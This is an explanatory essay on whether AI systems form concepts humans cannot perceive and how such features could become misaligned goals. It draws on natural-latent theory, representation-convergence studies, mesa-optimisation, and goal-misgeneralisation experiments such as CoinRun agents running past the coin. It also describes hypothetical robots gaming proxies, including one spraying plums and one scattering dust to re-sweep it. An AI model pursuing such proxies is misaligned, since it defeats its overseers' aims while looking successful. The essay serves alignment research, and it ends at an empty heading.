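Pierucci and colleagues also draw on theorems about what networks can compute. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, whether or not a person could follow the computation. The design of neural networks therefore doesn't restrict them to human concepts. But the theorems guarantee only that suitable parameter settings exist for each function, and don't cover which settings training will produce.

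### Whether human understanding has limits

Thomas Nagel, who used the example of bats to argue that some facts are beyond human concepts, developed the idea in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that some people can never form concepts that others have. Someone whose mental age never passes nine, for example, will never understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, the theory would still be true, and a philosopher among them who suspected that some truths were beyond them all would be right. Nagel saw no reason to assume that ordinary adults are free of such limits.

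In his article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. On McGinn's account, the property itself need not be strange, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily. His proposed example for humans was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

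Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a much more hopeful view. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine can understand and $C_H$ for those a human interpreter can understand. The set $C_M \setminus C_H$ may be large, but people could learn many of the concepts in it with some effort and a good explanation. Only those that people could not learn even with such help are alien. Their conjecture, *explanatory optimism*, is that humans can understand everything important for such a system's behaviour (the strong form), or most of it (the weak form), given enough time and aids such as external memory.

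Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for the conjecture's truth, and they invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. Making it precise would take substantial work, because the conjecture covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has yet defined. Until somebody defines it, a defender could claim that any incomprehensible system falls outside the class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue that interpretability research depends on the weak form, since researchers could not explain a network if they could not understand most of its important concepts. That is a good reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it is not evidence that it is.

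The conjecture rests on an analogy with computers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above a certain threshold can likewise understand whatever another can. But carrying out a computation doesn't guarantee understanding it. A person with enough paper could do every multiplication in a neural network and get the right output with no idea what the numbers along the way represented. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that a compressed file may be no easier to understand than the original, though it contains the same information in fewer symbols.

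McGinn's example is also a poor guide to networks, because the link between brains and consciousness is unusually hard to study. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can read every number inside a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part. They may still fail to understand what they see, but not for lack of access. Nagel's argument leaves it possible that some machine will form concepts that no human can grasp, but it does not show how often that happens or whether it has happened yet.

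### Why the world might favour the same concepts

People who have never met often form the same concepts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of water, a concept that societies on different continents developed without a shared language or schooling. Such concepts are also easy to pass on. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn to recognise one from a few examples or a short description, because they already sort fruit in much the same way as the person teaching them. By contrast, explaining what a horse is to people who have no horses takes much longer.

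The *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends this observation to machines. It is the claim that many different learning systems arrive at much the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's terms, but does not prove the hypothesis.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have two copies of a daily newspaper, $X_1$ and $X_2$, bought at different shops. The two copies have the same articles, but each has its own smudges. To explain why the copies are so alike, each agent supposes that there is some hidden quantity behind them, which statisticians call a *latent variable*, $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that once $\Lambda$ is known, one copy gives no further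 information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition, *redundancy*, is that either copy is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

The day's edition meets both conditions. Anyone can read it off either copy, and once they know it, seeing the smudges on one copy doesn't help them predict the smudges on the other. "The edition plus the smudges on the first copy" meets the mediation condition but fails redundancy, because nobody can work out the first copy's smudges from the second. "Whether the front page has a photograph" is redundant, since either copy shows it, but it doesn't meet the mediation condition because the copies have much more in common than that.

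If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the resemblance. Bob's latent must account for everything the two copies share, including their edition, so it must determine the edition. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first copy, smudges included, as his latent, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. He could equally use the second copy. Alice's latent can be a function of whichever he picks only if she can read it off each copy separately, which is the redundancy condition.

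The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container is a more scientific example. Any large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. An observer who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the motion of molecules in one portion by measuring those in a distant portion. An alien physicist who could predict the gas's behavior as well as a human would therefore need some quantity from which a human could calculate the temperature.

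Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for this. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a woman flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. If every degree of bias was equally likely to begin with, someone who sees one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

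Wentworth and Lorell suggest two intuitive reasons why many kinds of mind might settle on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that fully explains the connection between the parts of what is being modeled, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest quantity that each part reveals on its own, so a system can still infer it when some inputs are missing. They have not proved that learning systems will behave this way.

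The guarantee also has limits that matter for features humans cannot perceive. Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts and make the same predictions about those parts. A person without an ultraviolet sensor makes no predictions about ultraviolet readings, so the theorem does not guarantee that the plum-picking robot's concept of ultraviolet brightness will translate into that person's terms. With a suitable instrument, the person might come to share the concept.

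Neither condition depends on human perception. The networks that predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays could do so from either the coarse structure of an image or its fine detail. This is roughly the kind of redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell describe, in a pattern that radiologists had not noticed. The structure of the world may make some concepts natural to learn even though people have missed them.

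In the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that the hypothesis fails and an AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien where it matters, a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks that if so, people could hardly convey their values to an AI at all.

### How far models agree with one another

If the world favours certain concepts, separately trained networks should come to organise information in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. As vision models and language models grow larger, the paper reports, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. Huh and colleagues treat an image and its caption as two views of the same world, and conjecture that models are converging on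 a shared statistical model of it.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each pair $i$, the researchers find the $k$ most similar pictures and the $k$ most similar captions, with $k = 10$, and work out what share of the two groups matches:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

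The final score is the average over all pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. On average, the two models agreed on between one and two neighbours out of ten, while chance would give about a tenth of a neighbour. They therefore agree more than chance would predict, but are still some way from representing the world in the same way.

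*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, even unrelated representations seem to match. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so there are more chances of a close match by luck.

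To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and then searched for the best match again. They repeated this many times to find the level $\tau$ that only about one shuffled score in twenty exceeds. They then rescaled the real score $s$ so that only agreement above that level counts:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

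The correction affected some measures much more than others. One common measure compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between this measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly had the same items as neighbours, but not the same distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, on which models converge on local relations among things rather than on one complete layout. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared layout would imply shared neighbours but not vice versa.

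Koepke and colleagues question how local this agreement is. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, and the language model can find captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both worked with pictures, or both with text, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the fall. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours also grew, staying at 1% of the collection.

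They then measured agreement in more detail on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences, but only 51–58% on one that takes account of the full order of similarities. More detailed captions increased agreement, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Even 0.008 is far above chance in a collection of that size, so the models share some detail, but most of what they share is broad kinds such as cars and dogs. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to von Uexküll's animals, whose perceptual worlds overlap without being the same.

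Part of the dispute is about what should count as convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank standards for convergence from weak to strong. They find that the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it meets one of the weakest. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the evidence to models that predict how a visual scene will change, which are closer to those an acting system would use for planning. It reports some convergence among these models, within limits set by their design.

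### Agreement between machines and agreement with people

Two machines can share a concept that no human has. Pierucci and colleagues make this point in general terms. The relabelling experiment comes close to an example, since two networks relied on much the same faint patterns, which people had missed.

Models may also agree because they were trained on similar data. Vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed to capture what human eyes see, and language models learn from what people chose to write. These sources would give different models similar broad categories even if many other categories also fit the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure, but finds no good reason to follow the Platonic hypothesis in identifying that structure with a deeper reality.

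There is some evidence that when networks develop similar representations, those representations also tend to resemble people's. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites work by Hosseini and colleagues that linked convergence between networks to their ability to predict brain activity. Pierucci and colleagues describe a related proposal that features common to many networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features peculiar to one network need not. For networks trained on human-made data, then, similarity between networks is moderately good evidence of similarity to people. But the brain does much visual processing that people cannot describe, and a network might resemble that processing without using any concept a person could put into words.

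Researchers have also found many familiar concepts inside language models, including sentiment, location, truth and refusal. Wentworth and Lorell cite human-interpretable structure in networks as evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues are more cautious, because many of the methods start with a human label and look for something inside the model that matches it. A search for "sentiment" cannot turn up a concept that nobody has named. Researchers tend to judge even methods that start without labels by whether people can label what they find. These results show that models contain many human concepts, but they are much weaker evidence about what else the models contain.

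### Three pressures towards unfamiliar concepts

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons an AI might not share human concepts. One is that the world can be classified in many ways, and the ways people choose reflect human needs and brains. A visitor from another planet might have no use for many human categories. If this is right, an AI will not share them unless its makers take steps to ensure it.

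Training a system to do a task well may also push it away from human concepts, since it might discover others that are more useful for the task. Better concepts can take more computation to use, though. Nobody calculates the path of a cannonball with quantum mechanics, because classical mechanics gives a good enough answer with far less work. But advanced concepts sometimes save work, as when a mathematician recognises that a difficult new problem is a case of something already solved. The essay predicts that the amount of computation required will matter less as systems become more capable.

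If the real structure of the world is very different from how people conceive of it, pressure to model the world accurately will also move a system further from human concepts. This is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, since all capable minds might converge on the same concepts and humans might not have reached them yet. The hypothesis conflicts mainly with the idea that the world leaves the choice of concepts open.

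The essay considers concepts of everyday things, such as dogs, tables and people, fairly safe from these pressures. A system that can reliably tell dogs from everything else may have no better method than using the features people use. The history of human thought gives this some support, since modern physics has replaced ancient Greek physics while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Hu's examples of concepts that people have revised fit the same pattern, including the reclassification of Pluto and the discovery that the morning star and the evening star are one object.

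This reassurance depends heavily on the word "reliably". A classifier that relies on non-robust features agrees with people about which pictures show dogs only as long as nobody has tampered with the pictures. The essay's claim is about systems that have got past this stage, and the essay explicitly does not claim that every system will.

Theoretical concepts seem much less secure, according to the essay, because people themselves keep replacing them with better ones. The essay also raises doubts about concepts that serve a particular activity. A chess pawn, for example, is a piece of wood with certain rules attached, and nobody would think of grouping pieces of wood that way unless they were playing or inventing the game. A system that works on problems people have never considered may need many such concepts, and the world's structure would do little to push it towards human ones.

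Yudkowsky groups concepts differently in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones best where they only help to predict the natural world, and says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in concepts that partly depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand", since a system that never experiences effort may have no such category. He puts human values in this last group.

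The two accounts seem to disagree about electrons, a clearly theoretical concept. Both can be right if an advanced system has a recognisable concept of the electron and also uses deeper concepts that no physicist has thought of. Yudkowsky's division is more worrying for goals, because under it an AI could share nearly all of humanity's ordinary knowledge and still have very different concepts of help, harm or control.

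### The pull of the training data

Large language models, however, learn mostly from human writing, and later training shapes them further with human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues therefore expect a large overlap between the models' concepts and people's. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* partly accepts the stronger view that anyone who has learned a human language has thereby learned the concepts it expresses. Even if the world can be classified in many ways, human text uses particular ones, and a model must learn them to predict what people will write.

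Learning human concepts helps a model predict human text, but tracking habits that writers don't notice can help too. Pierucci and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model might combine an argument's structure, its use of pronouns and its rare words into a single pattern that no one has a concept for. The suggestion is hypothetical, but nothing in the task of predicting text rules it out.

Later training can also weaken the pull toward human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Lee, Cho and Kiela on agents that first learned to communicate in human language and were then rewarded only for success at a task. The agents' messages remained useful to one another but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it. The experiment concerned messages rather than internal concepts, but it shows that agents that start with human language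 won't necessarily keep to it once training stops rewarding it.

Systems that learn from other kinds of data may have no pull toward human concepts. A genome isn't text written for people to read, and a gas sensor's output isn't divided into human categories. Pierucci and colleagues point to *electronic noses*, which identify substances from how an array of sensors responds over time, and to touch sensors that record how a soft surface deforms. A model called T3 learns shared representations from 13 different touch sensors across 11 tasks. People's vocabulary for touch is patchy, and languages differ widely in how easily their speakers can name smells. A model may need to make distinctions in these areas that people neither notice nor have words for.

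Even so, non-human data can lead to familiar concepts. TweetyBERT, a model trained on recordings of canary song without human labels, learned to separate notes, syllables and phrases. A similar model for dolphins recovered the already known category of signature whistles. Another model arranged odorous molecules by how they smell to people, and the arrangement also predicted how distantly related animals respond to them. These cases favour the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the models' groupings matched categories that biologists or other animals already used. They also share the weakness of the searches inside language models. The researchers could recognise a syllable or a signature whistle because they already had the concept, but had no comparable way to recognise a grouping that was new to them.

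## How a feature people cannot see could become a goal

A network that only makes predictions has no goals, however unfamiliar the patterns it uses. Four things have to happen before one of those patterns becomes a goal that conflicts with what people wanted. First, the pattern has to predict reward during training. Second, the part of the system that judges or chooses has to come to depend on it. Third, the system has to search for ways to get more of it. Fourth, the pattern has to stop coinciding with what people wanted, because until then a system that pursues it behaves as they hoped. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

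### How an evaluator comes to rely on an unseen feature

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and reward. Many such systems contain a *critic*, a learned evaluator that predicts how much reward a situation or plan will bring. Another component, the *actor*, chooses actions, and training adjusts it towards those that lead to high scores from the critic. The critic learns from rewards, so it will use any feature that predicts them.

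Suppose the plum-picking robot has a critic, and the inspector's points accurately reflect each plum's true quality $q$, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The robot can't measure quality directly, but it has two clues. One is how good the plum looks to the human eye, $h$, which equals $q$ plus noise of variance 1. The other is the plum's ultraviolet brightness, $n$, which equals $q$ plus noise of variance 0.25. If everything follows a bell curve and the two sources of noise are independent, the best estimate weights each clue by one over the variance of its noise. That gives $h$ a weight of 1 and $n$ a weight of 4. The general fact that plums average 0 also gets a weight of 1, so the estimate is

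$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot h + 4 \cdot n}{1 + 1 + 4} = \frac{h + 4n}{6}.$$

The unseen feature gets four times the weight of the visible one, although nothing has gone wrong in training. The average squared error of this estimate is about 0.17. A critic that used only the visible clue would have an error of 0.5, three times as large, while one that used only ultraviolet brightness would have an error of 0.2. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the critic strongly towards using $n$ and only weakly towards using $h$.

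For this to happen, the robot's sensors must register the feature, and the feature must carry information about reward that the clues people can see lack. The feature must also be reasonably easy for the network to learn. All of these conditions held for the image classifiers that learned non-robust features, which is good evidence that this part of the process is possible.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes an imaginary chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. The critic can read the internal states of a model that predicts the user's reply. At first, it might check only whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing". Later, it might learn to mark down text that conflicts with what the model represents as true, which would be a kind of honesty. But the model also represents what the user believes. Marking down text that conflicts with those beliefs is about as simple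 and predicts the ratings better, so according to the essay, it would probably displace honesty.

Those two patterns are easy to describe, but according to the essay, the critic could also plausibly end up with a "messy kludge of patterns" that predicts reward well but matches no human concept. The critic reads internal states that are long lists of numbers, so the patterns it finds need not have names. The essay stresses that current language models don't work this way. They have no separate critic, and their reasoning starts from human text, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

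The natural abstraction hypothesis may be less reassuring about a system's goals than about its model of the world. A comment on the essay points out that the world's structure shapes a model of the world, whereas a critic is a model of the reward signal. The critic takes its inputs from the world-model and so largely inherits that model's concepts, but it can combine them in ways that the world's structure does not favour. A reply argues that rewards can still carry a lot of information over the whole of training, especially when a capable model assigns them by stated criteria. Such rewards might teach a critic fairly human standards. Even then, the critic can combine familiar concepts into a weighted sum that nobody could put into words.

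### Reflexes and planned goals

A system can respond to a feature without trying to get more of it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct and may not know that this will provide food in winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. A beaver that planned for silence could move away from the stream. Similarly, a robot with a reflex for ultraviolet brightness would pack any bright plastic it came across, while one that planned to get more brightness might go looking for plastic.

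To plan for a feature, a system needs a world-model that includes the feature and a way of choosing between predicted outcomes. For example, a robot's critic might react to a faint texture in the current camera image. If the robot's world-model predicts only where objects will be and roughly how they will look, the robot will favour the texture wherever it happens to appear but will be unable to plan for more of it.

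Engineers sometimes build the search for good outcomes into a system. The best chess and Go programs combine a hand-written search through possible moves with learned judgements about positions. In the imaginary chatbot, the actor looks for a better text whenever the critic's score is too low. In systems like these, a feature people cannot see affects what the search finds if it affects the score, even if the network hasn't learned to plan.

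A network might also learn to search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this *mesa-optimisation*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good network settings. If training produces a network that does its own searching, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers do not set this objective directly, because training selects networks for their behaviour.

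Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce such a network. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy, and training can apply a total amount of optimisation $P$. It costs $f(x)$ to produce a network that can do an amount $x$ of its own optimisation in whatever situation it meets. Training divides the rest of its effort among the $N$ situations, so each one receives

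$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 1$, which raises the total for each kind from 50 to 50.5, so learning to search is barely worthwhile. With ten kinds, the best choice is $x = 5$, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, the best choice is to put all of training's effort into producing a network that searches, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. They also say training might not produce search, because pressure for fast answers favours ready-made rules, and because training that proceeds by small improvements may never reach a search procedure that is useless until nearly complete.

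In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Agents built from language models can now complete tasks that require intermediate steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door to reach its goal succeeded every time. This doesn't prove that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what happens inside the network. But an unseen feature could matter as a goal even in a system that doesn't meet that definition, provided the system competently finds new ways to get more of the feature.

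### When the feature and the aim come apart

In the orchard, a careful search does no harm at first. Ordinary plums with a score of 2 have an average quality of exactly 2, so a robot that picks the highest-scoring plums from a large crop will pick excellent fruit. The goal causes trouble only if $n$ can rise without $q$.

Suppose the robot discovers a clear crop spray that makes plums brighter in ultraviolet but doesn't improve them. It can now choose between two plums:

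| Plum | $h$ | $n$ | Robot's score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks average, and spray has raised its $n$ from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Looks superb, no spray | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot prefers the sprayed plum. Each further unit of ultraviolet brightness would add 0.67 to the plum's score, and another plum would have to look four units better to match that increase.

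This happens only if the robot keeps using the same score after it has learned what the spray does. A robot that cared about quality and treated brightness as evidence would disregard brightness it had added itself. Further training could also correct the score, as long as the inspector still rewarded true quality. If spraying became so common that the variance of the noise in $n$ rose from 0.25 to 4, the best estimate of quality would become $(4h + n)/9$. The sprayed plum would then score 0.11 and the superb one 1.33. The unseen goal survives only if training has stopped, cases where brightness and quality differ are too rare, or the rewards don't reflect that difference. Human raters may leave such a goal uncorrected because they can't tell the good outcomes from the bad ones.

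A proxy can fail even if the outside world doesn't change, because the system may discover a new option. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot's goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and it eventually finds that the soil in a potted plant is a better source than the floor.

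*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place when the cases that separate it from the true goal are rare enough. If one training level in a thousand separates them, an agent that fails only on those levels loses just 0.1% of the available reward, which may be close enough to the best possible average. The paper proposes minimising the agent's greatest *regret* instead, where regret is the difference between the reward the agent gets on a level and the most it could have got. An agent that pursues the proxy has large regret on the levels that separate the two goals, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that an agent that comes close enough to the minimum will not pursue the proxy in the kinds of situation the paper analyses. The inspector wouldn't have to know about ultraviolet light to use this method,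 but some training levels would have to include a difference between brightness and quality, and the rewards on those levels would have to be correct.

Training may also contain no revealing cases, as in the original orchard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves in general that it can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. Even informative data sometimes don't help. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward when the lamp lights. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp. But if pressing the button is the only way to light it, an agent that values button presses acts exactly like one that values light, and training that selects agents for their behaviour can't separate them.

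### CoinRun and the agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed trained agents pursuing the wrong goal in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, where it starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The team trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn general skills. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

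The team then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning the agent's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal it was supposed to learn does not. An agent that got stuck would have failed in a different and usually less dangerous way.

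To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. It might come from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or from a device $d$ that follows fixed rules without any goal. They average each explanation over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

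Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward and the first number is larger than the second. The team applied this test to constructed paths in a small grid world. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

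Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in new levels. Even the original agent didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

The team also tested the agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The critic gave much higher scores at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic scored highly, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The reward was for getting the coin, the critic gave high scores for being next to the wall, and the actor moved right. An evaluator's scores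 may therefore depend on an unseen feature that never becomes the system's goal, and the system's behaviour may depend on a feature that its evaluator doesn't score highly.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. One agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for using keys to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of its keys in the corner of the screen.

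These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn a proxy and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. They are weaker evidence that the agent plans, because an agent that has learned to move right might do so by reflex. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### What later experiments added

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in a system that its makers had not designed to show it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following the new bot and losing points, even though its observations included the points it had received.

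In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, these agents usually destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

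New training methods can help even without more reward information. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE learned from the original levels, then continued learning without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. Predicting what an agent will learn is still difficult. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a series of training stages shapes an agent's goals. Language-model agents can also be drawn to useless objects that look like goals. In the key-and-door experiment, the key still affected the agent's route after researchers removed the door and the key no longer had any use.

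In all of these cases, people could see the proxy. Anyone who watches a few games can tell that the CoinRun agent is running to the right, and the researchers knew what to test because they had always placed the coin there. If they couldn't see the proxy, they might not know which levels to build. Varying the conditions widely could still separate some unseen features from the reward. For example, changing the robot's camera or the lighting might break an unnoticed link between ultraviolet brightness and the reward. But some links survive wide variation. The networks that predicted recorded race from X-rays, for instance, also succeeded on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

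### Evolution and the taste for sweetness

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that training can produce unexpected goals in beings that do plan. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors pass on their genes, including eating well. But they point out that a desire for nutrition itself would have required genes to build a concept of nutrition, supply knowledge about which foods were nutritious and connect both to the desire to eat. Making sugar taste good was much easier, and it worked because sweet foods tended to be nutritious in the ancestral environment.

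People later found new ways to satisfy the desire, and the tastiest foods they can make are often unhealthy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of the book, Robin Hanson summarises its other examples, including the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception. Sweetness followed all four steps of the path: the taste predicted success, people came to value it, they planned ways to get more of it, and technology separated it from nutrition.

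Hubinger and colleagues explain why evolution relied on proxies such as a dislike of pain. Early humans could not perceive DNA, so their genes would have had to supply a model of it. Aiming directly at reproduction would also have required a lot of calculation. A child would have had to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a dislike of pain immediately gives the child a reason to avoid it. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy with evolution to withstand intense scrutiny. They use it to illustrate a mismatch between what is selected for and what is pursued, and to show that such a mismatch is possible.

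The analogy with evolution is particularly loose for goals that depend on unseen features. People can taste sweetness but had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas with the plum robot, people understand the target but can't see the proxy. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the related objection that evolution couldn't attach rewards to the concept of genetic fitness because ancestral humans didn't have it, while AI systems encounter human values directly in their training. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding a trait doesn't require having it, just as a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that understanding human values is enough to hold them. But one reason evolution produced proxies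 still doesn't apply to AI, since training can reward a concept that the system already has. A proxy like ultraviolet brightness would remain useful, because it helps the robot estimate quality even if the robot understands what quality is.

Evolution also had no supervisor. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to animal breeding instead. (*Gradient descent*, the usual method of training networks, makes many small adjustments that improve performance.) Breeders have a purpose, and they can inspect each generation and change what they select for. This improves the outlook for most traits, but less for unseen ones, because breeders can't select against what they can't detect.

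Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent directly adjusts billions of settings. They infer that natural selection favored simple solutions much more strongly, and use this to argue that AI training won't reproduce human friendship or honesty. The difference also makes human tastes a poor guide to the proxies a network might learn, because a network has room not only for something as simple as the genome's link between sugar and pleasure, but also for a weighted sum of forty thousand pixel comparisons.

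A comment on *The evolution argument sucks* suggests that learning within a human lifetime is a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is, since a person's brain changes in response to its own rewards and to a great deal of language. People who learn this way care about many things besides reward, such as reputation, careers and honesty. They can name most of these, which is some evidence against goals that depend on features people cannot perceive. The comment adds that experiments on actual language models are better evidence than either analogy.

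### How likely this route is

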